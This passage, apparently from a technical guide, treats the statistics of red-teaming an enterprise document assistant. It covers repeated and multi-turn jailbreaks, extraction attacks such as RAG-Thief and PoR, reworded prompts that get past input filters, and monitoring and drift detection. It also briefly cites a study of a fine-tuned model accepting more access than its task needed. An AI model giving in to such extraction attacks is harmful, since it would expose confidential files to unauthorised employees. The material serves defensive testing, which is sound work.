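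Some testers save money by stopping at the first success. If the firm stopped sending a prompt once it had leaked, the three successful prompts would produce three flags instead of ten, while the other 37 would still produce 185 failures. The ASR would drop from 5% to about 1.6%, even though the assistant behaved the same way and 7.5% of the prompts still produced a leak.

Ending the whole test at the first leak biases the estimate upward if the tester reports one divided by the number of prompts sent. With a true rate of 5%, this estimate averages nearly 16%, because an early leak produces a very high figure. Stopping early is fine in a pass-or-fail test with a size fixed in advance, where the assistant passes only if none of 299 random prompts causes a leak. An assistant with a true rate of 1% would pass this test about 5% of the time. But if the firm repeated the test with new prompts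 until the assistant passed, the same assistant would have about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

Other methods use early results to decide which prompt to send next. This can save responses but leave parts of the suite untested. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested such a method on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. When the number of responses equaled the number of prompts in the set, the method had tried only 26% of the prompts, and with twice as many responses it had tried 51%. The estimate for the untried prompts came entirely from the prior, so anyone who reports a rate from such a test should also report how many prompts were tried.

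### Attacks outside the sample

The firm's tester wrote the 40 document prompts from the attacks she could think of, rather than drawing them from a population. Miller's method treats a test's questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite set, which is a convenient assumption but hard to justify for hand-written probes. Zhou and colleagues similarly call the random-sample interpretation of their own data an idealisation, because they used the most recent programming problems rather than a random selection.

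A narrow interval can therefore be far from the rate that matters. When LeakDojo attacked GPT-5.1 with the Enron e-mails, RAG-Thief succeeded on eight of 200 queries. Even if all 200 were independent, the exact interval would be 1.7% to 7.7%, but PoR succeeded 99% of the time. More RAG-Thief queries would have narrowed the interval without bringing it closer to 99%. An interval can also be too high, since a skilled tester who concentrates on known weaknesses may succeed more often than most real attackers.

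Kaur requires that the test prompts represent what the system will face in use, and that success on them reflect a general property of the system rather than its response to particular wordings. A large sample alone doesn't ensure either. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to attack an assistant, so the firm can't draw a random sample of them.

The firm has a list of its confidential documents, so it could draw 300 at random and use the same prompt template to ask for each one from an ordinary employee's account, or test them all if there are few enough. If none of the 300 leaked and the detector missed nothing, the firm could put an upper bound of about 1% on the share of these documents that would leak in response to that template. Another template might still extract most of the documents.

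## What does the rate say about an attacker who repeats or adapts the attempt?

An attack success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, but someone who wants a particular document needs only one success. If the engineering firm's assistant declines to repeat the letter about a colleague's illness, the employee can send the same message again, try other words, or follow up on a detail in the answer. Even if each attempt is unlikely to work, she may have a high chance of eventually getting the letter.

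### Independent attempts

Suppose each attempt leaks with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. The chance of a clean test, (1 − *p*)^*k*, is then also the chance that an attacker fails *k* times, so

P(at least one leak in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.5%, the chance of a leak is 22% after 50 attempts, 63% after 200 and 99% after 1,000. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give a similar example, in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. They warn that the formula may not hold when attackers adapt or when requests differ in difficulty.

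They also tried repetition on Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023, with 50 harmful requests and no jailbreak. In the ordinary test, their three detectors found no successes. When they collected 100 responses to each request, a judge based on the model Qwen3 found at least one success for half of the requests. If every response had the same chance of success, a 0.7% chance would produce this result. At that rate, a test with one response to each of 50 requests would find no successes 70% of the time.

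A detector that searched for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, although some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject. Repeated attempts give the detector more chances to make a mistake, as well as giving the attacker more chances to succeed. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one harmless response in a set of 200. Anyone who reports success over many attempts therefore needs a much more accurate detector, or a person to read the flagged responses.

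### Prompts with different chances

The formula uses one value of *p*, but an ASR is an average over prompts that may have very different chances of success. The table compares three assistants that each receive the same 200 prompts and leak in 0.5% of attempts on average.

| How the leaks are spread | One random prompt sent 200 times | All 200 prompts sent once |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt leaks 0.5% of the time | 63% | 63% |
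| 20 prompts leak 5% of the time, the others never | 10% | 64% |
| One prompt always leaks, the others never | 0.5% | 100% |

In the last row, an employee who picks a useless prompt will never succeed by repeating it. If she tries different prompts, she has a 50% chance of succeeding by the hundredth. In general, when the chance of success varies between prompts, an attacker is less likely to succeed by repeating one random prompt and more likely to succeed by trying many.

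The firm's run looks more like the last row than the first. If the 5% rate for document prompts applied to every attempt independently, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 92% of the time. But if the rates observed for the 40 prompts are the true ones, an employee who picks one at random and sends it 50 times succeeds only if it is one of the three that leak, which happens 7.5% of the time. An employee who sends 20 different prompts once each succeeds 74% of the time.

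The tester can't be sure that the other 37 prompts never leak, because she sent each only five times. If each leaked 1% of the time, their 185 responses would still contain no leak in about 16% of such runs. An employee who sent one of these prompts 50 times would then have a 39% chance of at least one leak.

Chouldechova and colleagues studied the effect of such small chances after finding an unequal comparison in earlier research. A jailbreak called Generation Exploitation had a published success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for another called GCG. But Generation Exploitation's rate was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG's was based on only one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

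They therefore repeated the experiment with 100 harmful prompts and two Llama 2 models. They collected 49 responses per prompt at each of 49 decoding settings, such as different temperatures. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

The difference arises because the chance of success varied across prompts. With more randomness, many prompts became less likely to work, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average. But a prompt with a 2% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 49 attempts. If the engineering firm raised its assistant's temperature, the 5% success rate might stay the same while repeated attempts became more likely to succeed.

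Repeating a plain request can work nearly as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' study, unaltered and at a very high temperature, and collected 50 responses to each. They got at least one success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 attempts, though a different judge scored it. Many of the 160 requests were harmless, so neither figure measures danger very well, but the comparison suggests that most of the jailbreak's successes needed no special technique.

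### Predicting success over many attempts

Sending every prompt 1,000 times is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result from fewer attempts. They treat each request's chance of success as a random draw from a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, *α* and *β*. After estimating these from *n* attempts per request, they predict the share of requests that succeed at least once in *N* attempts:

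ASR after *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, the predicted share for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%. When *α* is smaller, more of the requests have a chance of success close to zero on each attempt, so additional attempts raise the share more slowly.

Feng and colleagues tested the Beta method on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed rate into the formula for independent attempts, was off by 12.0 points. It treats a request that failed in all 100 attempts as one that will always fail. When the attack randomly changed letters and capitals in requests to GPT-4.1-mini, the true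 rate after 1,000 attempts was 92.6%. The Beta method predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%.

The number of attempts also changed which attack looked stronger. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write suffixes for harmful requests did better than the random letter changes. By 15 attempts the letter changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes. A developer who tested only one attempt per request would have wrongly concluded that the suffixes were the greater threat.

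The estimates of *α* and *β* hold only for the requests, attack, model and judge that produced them. A Beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as *N* grows. But if a permission check removes the confidential letter before the model sees it, the chance of copying it is exactly zero, however often the attacker repeats the request. The firm would therefore have to fit the curve only to prompts that brought a protected chunk into the model's input. The example with the search log had eight such prompts, with five responses each, which is far too little data.

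*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when people send a very large number of different prompts. For instance, a developer who can test 900 prompts may want to know how dangerous the worst of 90,000 will be. The forecast uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may both fail in a test even if one would work once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion.

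Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues draw on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They assume that the highest probabilities follow a pattern called a Gumbel tail, in which

−log(−log *Q*(*n*)) rises in a straight line with log *n*

They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger *n*. Suppose *Q*(100) is 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and *Q*(1,000) is 1 in 100, or 10⁻². The exponent has halved while *n* grew tenfold. If this continues, *Q*(10,000) is 10⁻¹, or 10%, and *Q*(100,000) is 10^−0.5, or 32%. So even if no prompt in a test of 1,000 worked more than about once in a hundred attempts, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would include one that works about a third of the time.

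The main experiment used machine-written questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

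These probabilities were mostly for one particular harmful sentence, and the researchers could calculate them from the model's word probabilities without generating any text. In a smaller experiment, they instead collected 100 to 500 responses per question. The engineering firm has five responses per prompt, so its estimate for a single prompt can only be a multiple of 20%, and it couldn't distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from zero.

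The method also requires the test prompts and the later prompts to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that attackers may adjust their queries to the model, and they didn't test how accurate the forecasts remain when attackers do this. A forecast from 900 requests that ask openly for the letter may therefore be useless against someone who finds a new way to ask.

### Whether a successful prompt works again

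One success may be enough to breach confidentiality, because the employee who has read the letter still knows its contents when her next attempt fails. A prompt that works repeatedly is worse in other ways, because she can share it with colleagues or reuse it for other documents, and an answer she gets several times is less likely to be a hallucination.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, counted a jailbreak prompt as successful only if a judge model called the result harmful several times in a row. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, and they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge. So although the result is good evidence that judges can be inconsistent, it is weak evidence that the models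 would refuse a repeated attempt. Some of the test sets also had only ten prompts.

Counting a prompt as leaking only if every attempt succeeds would hide leaks in the engineering firm's run. Only one of the 40 document prompts leaked in all five responses, so the firm would report a rate of 2.5%. But 7.5% of the prompts leaked at least once, and that rate is more relevant if a single disclosure is enough to cause harm.

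### Attackers who change the next message

An adaptive attacker uses earlier responses to decide what to send next. A fixed probe suite does not test this, because its author wrote every prompt before the test began.

Earlier responses are especially useful when the target is a document store, because a leaked letter may name another employee or a project to search for next. Of the six attacks in LeakDojo, four use earlier responses to choose their queries, and two, TGTB and GEN-PIDE, use prepared queries. Adapting doesn't always help, since TGTB extracted far more from GPT-5.1 than the adaptive RAG-Thief did. An attacker can also reuse wording that works and change only the name. If the prompt that leaked five times out of five works equally well for other colleagues' letters, the employee's success rate from then on is close to 100%, whatever the average for the suite.

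*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares single prompts with conversations in which the attacker can react to the model's answers. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the result. They tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, multi-turn attacks |
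|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks about as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 against single prompts, but the multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against it. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models, although a third of the single prompts worked against it. A firm that chose its model by single-prompt results could pick one that is much weaker against multi-turn attacks.

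The increases may not come from adaptation, because a conversation also gives the attacker more messages. Ten independent single prompts to GPT-5.4, each with a 2.7% chance of success, would succeed at least once 24% of the time, almost exactly the multi-turn rate. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes more generally that one multi-turn method may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget. But extra messages can't explain the lower rates for the Nova models, because another attempt never reduces the chance of having succeeded at least once. The single prompts and the conversations must also have differed in difficulty, at least for those models.

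*MultiBreak* (2026) made a closer comparison by using the same harmful goals for single prompts and for conversations of two to six turns, with one attempt at each. It found that conversations exposed more weaknesses. But a six-turn conversation still gives the attacker six messages instead of one. To isolate the benefit of adapting, a tester would have to give an attacker with prepared prompts the same number of messages.

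Conley and Chang tested models without the system prompts, filters and document stores of real products, and they deliberately favoured prompts that tend to succeed, so the engineering firm can't apply their percentages to its own assistant. The category closest to the firm's problem is prompt extraction, where 31 of 75 multi-turn attacks succeeded across the 15 models. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason for the firm to include multi-turn attacks in its own test.

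### Defences tuned to known wording

Developers of defences read the same published attacks as the people who write probe suites. Suppose a developer builds a filter that blocks suspicious questions, runs a public suite after every change, and keeps the changes that lower the success rate. The rate will fall whether the filter gets better at recognising attempts to extract documents or only at recognising the phrases in that suite. The developer can't tell which happened by running the same suite again, but can by testing the filter on prompts that played no part in the tuning.

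Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on an assistant with DeepSeek-V3 and the financial documents. An input filter using GPT-4.1-mini judged the intent of each message, and an output filter blocked responses that overlapped too much with the retrieved text. In each of the six attacks, they then replaced the request to copy with two new versions. The table gives cumulative leakage, with a range where the two versions differed.

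| Attack | No filter | Input filter | Input filter, reworded | Both filters, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGTB | 7.3% | 0.6% | 51–59% | 22–26% |
| GEN-PIDE | 57.5% | 0.2% | 48–60% | 21–27% |
| PoR | 48.7% | 0.2% | 52–58% | 21–27% |
| DGEA | 7.5% | 0.8% | 11–13% | 5% |
| IKEA | 13.6% | 0.3% | 25–52% | 12–30% |
| RAG-Thief | 30.3% | 2.0% | 12–23% | 3–9% |

With the input filter on, no known attack leaked more than 2.0%. The filter cut the number of documents leaked by GEN-PIDE from about 575 to two, but a reworded version extracted up to 596 with the filter still on. A reworded TGTB extracted about seven times as much with the filter on as the original did without it. Adding the output filter cut leakage from reworded attacks by roughly half or more, but they still leaked up to 30%.

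The experiment used one model and one knowledge base, so the figures for other assistants could be quite different. The input filter is still useful against people who copy an attack from a paper. But a tester who tried only the original six attacks would have reported that the defence nearly eliminated leakage.

The engineering firm could easily make this mistake with its 40 document prompts. If its developers used the three successful prompts to adjust a filter and then reran the suite, the 5% rate might drop to zero. To learn whether the letter is any safer, the firm would need new prompts from someone who hadn't seen the filter or the old suite, and who could change the prompts after each refusal.

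### Query limits and monitoring

Real attackers don't get unlimited attempts. An employee has to log in, the firm can cap the number of messages, and hundreds of strange questions about one colleague should attract attention. Zhang and colleagues chose 200 queries per attack partly because a larger number might trigger monitoring. An attack that needs 100,000 attempts may work in a laboratory but fail against a company that monitors its logs.

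How much a query limit helps depends on how many queries it allows. Within 200 queries, PoR extracted 883 e-mails from the assistant built on Gemini-3-flash, so a cap of 200 would not have prevented that leak. A daily cap may only slow the attacker down. At 20 messages a day and a 0.5% chance per message, the employee has a 10% chance of success on the first day and a 63% chance within ten days. The firm needs to know how many messages one person can send over weeks or months, including through other accounts.

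Monitoring can stop her sooner, but only if someone acts on the alarm. Suppose each message leaks with probability *p*, and each message that doesn't leak gets her account blocked with probability *d*. If she carries on until one or the other happens, then

P(leak before the block) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* = 0.5% and *d* = 5%, she gets a document 9% of the time before the firm blocks her. With *d* = 0.5%, she succeeds half the time. Claiming that monitoring keeps the risk low therefore requires measuring *d*, including against attackers who try to look like ordinary users. In the test by Naseh and colleagues, a classifier flagged only 1.2% of the yes-or-no questions that revealed whether a document was in the store. Even if the flags were independent, 70% of attacks with 30 such questions would have raised no flags.

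The firm should also measure how often ordinary questions raise an alarm, because staff will soon ignore a monitor that interrupts them all day. The most direct evidence would come from a test in which attackers try to get particular documents over several weeks, with the normal limits and monitoring switched on, and the firm records how many they obtain before anyone blocks them. Jones and colleagues also suggest applying their forecasts to live traffic, where a rise in the highest elicitation probability could give warning before the first failure.

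Query limits on each account do little to prevent accidental leaks. Suppose 500 employees each ask ten ordinary questions a day, 250 days a year, and one answer in 100,000 draws on a document that the user isn't allowed to read. The assistant will leak about a dozen times a year, even though no one comes near a query limit or asks anything suspicious.

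## How long does a result hold as the assistant and the probes change?

Suppose the engineering firm repeats its test after three months, and the detector flags 20 of 2,000 responses instead of 12, raising the attack success rate from 0.6% to 1.0%. The managers want to know whether the assistant has become worse at protecting documents. Since the first test, the provider may have updated the model, staff have uploaded files, and the scanner's vendor has replaced some prompts. Any of these changes, or chance, could explain the eight extra flags.

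### What can change between two tests

Drift is any change in the assistant, its documents, the probes or the detector that alters what a repeated test measures. Some drift changes how often the assistant leaks, and some changes only the measured rate.

| What changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model, or how the provider runs it | The provider updates the model under the same name | Can raise or lower the leak rate |
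| System prompt | A developer deletes the rule against quoting documents | Can raise or lower the leak rate |
| Retriever settings | The search fetches ten chunks instead of two | Changes which documents reach the model |
| Documents | The personnel office uploads a redundancy plan | Can raise the leak rate unnoticed if no probe asks for the plan |
| Permissions | An employee moves to the personnel office | Changes which responses count as leaks |
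| Probe suite | The vendor adds a new type of attack | Changes only the measured rate |
| Detector | The vendor replaces the judge model | Changes only the measured rate |

A new document can also lower the measured rate without protecting anything. In the earlier example, a question about parental leave fetched the handbook passage (similarity 0.82) and the letter about a colleague's illness (0.79). If someone uploads a list of common questions about parental leave that scores 0.81, it takes the letter's place among the two fetched chunks. A probe that used to extract the letter now fails, but a question that names the colleague may still fetch the letter.

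Retriever settings had a clearer effect in tests by Lyu and colleagues. Their attack extracted more as the number of fetched chunks rose from one to nine, while a stricter similarity threshold kept out loosely related text. Zhang and colleagues found large differences between models and components, and they measured less leakage when the retriever chose a varied set of chunks instead of the nearest ones. But the effect of a setting can depend on the model. When Huang and colleagues changed the retrieval rule, leakage changed clearly with two MiniMax models, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o leaked at close to the maximum rate under both rules.

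### Updates to the model

Many firms use a model that runs on a provider's servers, so it can change without the firm doing anything. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, which are web addresses that each serve one model, and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers counted only large, sudden shifts.

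They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and a shift in the reply to "x" is not evidence that the model leaks more. They asked four providers about suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two didn't answer.

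A model's behaviour can change considerably while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to simulated users with delusions or conspiracy theories. They compared their October 2025 results for the endpoint gpt-5-chat-latest with another project's results from August. The balance between harmful behaviour, such as flattery, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreement, had reversed, while ChatGPT-4o had stayed roughly the same. The comparison used few conversations and did not concern data leakage, but it is a good reason to avoid names ending in "latest", which a provider can point to a new version at any time.

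A different setting can greatly change a result even when the model stays the same. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, then asked it questions about whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its share of acceptable answers was 1.2 percentage points below that of a version trained on correct advice, a gap that could be due to chance. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. If the engineering firm tests its assistant with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money, the old result may no longer apply.

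System prompts can change unexpectedly too. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok users on X received a version with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

A newer model may be more or less resistant to attack. *JailMeter* tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were generally lower for newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models and found the highest success rate in the newest. With the same harmful requests and two types of attack, the rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so part of the increase may come from a better attacker.

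Comparing only the oldest and newest versions can also miss a bad one in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found this for the security of code written by Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models. The gap between working code and secure code was narrower in the newest versions than in the first, but wider in the middle ones. The widening appeared when the test allowed 50 attempts per task, but not with one.

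### Updates to the suite and the detector

Vendors of testing products regularly add attacks because a fixed suite soon misses new ones. CalypsoAI's *Release notes* (2025) for 30 May list more than 10,500 new prompts and a new type of attack that hides a harmful request in a routine task, such as completing code. On 27 August, CalypsoAI added more than 11,500 prompts, an attack that reverses words or letters, and a redesigned refusal checker. The new checker uses only the response, not the attack prompt, and counts error messages as refusals.

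These changes may all be improvements, but a customer who ran the current suite before and after the August release would have compared different prompts scored by different detectors. CalypsoAI also announced that the next release would rename the July pack the August pack and the August pack the September pack, so two reports that mention the "August attack pack" could refer to different prompts.

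The new method counts errors as refusals, which gives a lower rate than garak's method of leaving responses that can't be scored out of the denominator. If 500 of the engineering firm's 2,000 requests failed to connect, counting the failures as refusals would lower the ASR from 0.6% to 0.45%. It makes sense to count a security filter's message as a refusal, but a network failure is no evidence that the assistant would have protected the document.

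Results from different editions of a public benchmark are also hard to compare. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The previous edition had found an increase of 19.8 points for text models. The paper warns against taking the smaller increase as direct evidence of safer models, because the models, prompts, attacks and evaluators had all changed.

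Changing only the detector can greatly change the measured attack success rate (ASR). Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks written in languages with little training data and found an average ASR of 96.0% with a keyword detector and 2.7% with a judge based on Qwen3.

A new version of the same judge can cause trouble as well. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each. The right response depends on what has changed:

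- If all scores have shifted but their order is the same, the tester can adjust the threshold.
- If the order has changed, no new threshold will restore the old results, so the tester has to rescore the old items with the new judge.
- If nearly all scores are the same, the tester shouldn't use the new judge.

Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 calls to the judge on a fixed set of items before switching, to find out which case applies. They set the exact thresholds after seeing some of their results, though the rule then gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that in essay scoring, an update's effect is hard to predict even within one model family. Scoring agreement improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6.

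### Comparing 12 flags with 20

If nothing but the date differed between the engineering firm's two runs, would 20 flags instead of 12 be good evidence of a change? Assume for the moment that all responses are independent. The two runs together have 32 flags in 4,000 responses, a rate of 0.8%, so

*z* = (0.010 − 0.006) / √(0.008 × 0.992 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 1.4

The usual threshold is 1.96. If the assistant had not changed, a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, would occur about 16% of the time.

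This is also weak evidence that the assistant stayed the same, because the test is too small. If the true rate had doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%, two runs of 2,000 responses would give a significant result only about half the time. For an 80% chance, each run needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.006 × 0.994 + 0.012 × 0.988) / 0.006² ≈ 3,900 responses

A tester who sends each prompt several times needs even more responses. If the two flags among the general prompts came from different prompts, the design effect for the firm's original run is about 3.7. The firm would then need about 14,000 responses per run, or about 2,900 prompts sent five times each, if it used new prompts in each run.

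Sending the same prompts in both runs can lower the number, because the differences between prompts largely cancel out. Suppose the firm had sent 2,000 different prompts once each, with 12 leaks in the first run and 20 in the second. If 11 of the 12 leaked again, then nine prompts got worse and one got better. A split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely. But if none of the 12 leaked again, then 20 prompts got worse and 12 got better, which would happen by chance more than 20% of the time. Pairing the runs this way helps only if a prompt's first result predicts its second well. Miller gives formulas that combine pairing with the correction for grouped questions.

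Kaplan reports the minimum detectable drift, which is the smallest change that a test has an 80% chance of detecting and equals 2.8 standard errors of the difference. For the engineering firm's 40 document prompts, the earlier estimates imply that this standard error is about 4.5 percentage points when two runs use different prompts and about 1.0 when they use the same ones. The firm could therefore detect a change of about 13 points with new prompts and about 3 points with the old ones. The smaller figure applies only to the average over these 40 prompts, and an update may affect other prompts differently.

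The firm should also compare the results for each prompt. If a prompt that never leaked in five tries now leaks in all five, the overall rate for document prompts rises by only 2.5 points. But if that prompt's leak rate hadn't changed, the chance that all five leaks among the ten responses would fall in the same run is less than 1%.

### Separating the causes

When the assistant and the suite have both changed, the firm can run the old and new suites on both versions of the assistant. The table gives invented success rates for document prompts, assuming the same detector throughout and enough prompts to make chance variation negligible.

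| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 5% | 9% |
| New assistant | 2% | 10% |

If the firm had replaced the assistant and the suite at once, it would have seen a rise from 5% to 10% and might have concluded that the assistant leaked twice as much. But the new suite already gives 9% on the old assistant, so most of the increase comes from more effective prompts. Using only the old suite would also have been misleading, because the update would have appeared to prevent more than half of the leaks. This pattern would arise if the developers had blocked the wording of the old prompts without protecting the documents.

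The firm can separate the detector's effect without sending more prompts by saving every response and scoring them all with both the old and the new detector. The saved record has to include the fetched chunks and the account's permissions at the time. According to Promptfoo's *Release Notes* (2026), customers have been able to regrade existing scans since July 2025 without running them again.

The old assistant is harder to preserve. The firm needs a copy of its system prompt, settings, documents and permissions, and the provider has to keep the old model available. The firm should run the new suite on the old assistant before switching, because this may be impossible afterwards. If both the model and the documents have changed, running the new model on the saved documents also separates the effects of those two changes.

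A judge that runs on a provider's servers can change without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. Changes in the assistant can't affect these old items, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed. In tests with ratings of chatbot answers, the method recognised a real judge update in all 60 simulated runs when it used 200 labelled items and the judge rescored one after every five new answers. With 50 items and one rescored after every 20 answers, it recognised the update in only 7% of runs.

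Too few checks can also lead a team to blame the wrong component. When Li made the judge much harsher, using the smaller set of checks led to the chatbot being wrongly blamed for the drop in scores in 48 of 60 runs, because the alarm for the chatbot went off first.

### A routine for monitoring

The engineering firm needs a fixed set of probes to compare versions and a fresh set to find leaks that the fixed set misses. Its developers will learn the fixed prompts over time, and attackers will move on to others. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracked how the popularity of jailbreak prompts changed during 2023, using votes on a website where people shared them. The firm should report the success rates for the two sets separately, because the fresh prompts will differ in difficulty from one test to the next.

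Before comparing versions, the firm can run the fixed set twice on the same assistant. Kaplan did this with 40 model configurations and found a significant difference in two of them, the number expected by chance at a 5% threshold. He also found that results for an unmodified model varied by up to about three points between servers. If the firm's two runs differ by more than chance would explain, it needs to find the cause before it can attribute later differences to an update.

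Some changes should trigger a new test straight away:

- **Model, reasoning setting, system prompt or retriever:** run the fixed and fresh probes before release.
- **Permissions:** test the affected accounts with ordinary questions as well as attacks, and check directly which chunks the search passes to the model.
- **A new kind of confidential document:** write probes for it. Routine uploads can wait for the next scheduled test.
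- **Suite:** run the old and new versions side by side.
- **Detector:** rescore the saved responses and a set with human labels.

A monthly test covers unannounced changes. The firm could also use Chauvin and colleagues' method as an early warning, since hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, the method needs probabilities that many endpoints don't return. Only 23% of the working endpoints they found through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned them.

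Frequent testing produces false alarms. If nothing changes and the firm makes 12 independent comparisons a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm that year. Checking after every response raises the risk further. In Li's experiment, an ordinary significance test repeated after each observation gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

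If the firm fixes the number of comparisons at 12, it can divide the 5% equally among them and require a *p*-value below about 0.4% in each. To check as often as it likes, it needs a sequential test. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses one based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the model has changed. If the model hasn't changed, no strategy can make the stake grow on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

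Suppose the engineering firm accepts a rate of at most 0.6% for fresh prompts sent once each, and the gambler bets on 1.2%. Each flag multiplies the stake by 0.012/0.006, or 2, and each unflagged response multiplies it by 0.988/0.994, or about 0.994. After 20 flags in 2,000 responses, the stake is about 6.5, too low for an alarm. If the next 2,000 responses also contain 20 flags, it reaches about 42, so the firm should act. The 5% limit on false alarms holds only if each new prompt has at most a 0.6% chance of a flag, whatever happened before. Five responses to the same prompt therefore can't count as five separate bets.

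Richter and colleagues tested their method on three models whose safety training they had partly or wholly removed. The method detected even the smallest changes in toxic output nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, with a false alarm rate below 5%. Users can set a tolerance so that small, harmless changes don't raise an alarm. Detecting a change in rare leaks will usually take more responses than detecting a change in toxicity, because every response gets a graded toxicity score.

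These rules are for deciding whether a rate has changed. If a test shows that an ordinary employee can read the letter about her colleague's illness, the firm should fix that leak immediately, even if the stake is still far below 20.

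## What evidence would show that an assistant does not leak?

If one employee reads a letter that her account may not open, the engineering firm knows that its assistant leaks. No single observation could show that it doesn't. The evidence the firm needs depends on which of these claims it wants to make:

- At least one prompt makes the assistant leak.
- In a defined set of prompts, the share that leak is below some limit, such as 1%.
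- No prompt in that set leaks.

One response is enough to prove a leak, provided the firm knows who received it. A random sample with no leaks can put an upper bound on the share of prompts that leak, but it can't prove that none do, because an untested prompt may leak. If one prompt in 4,096 leaks, a random sample of 256 misses it 94% of the time.

### Why a proof is hard

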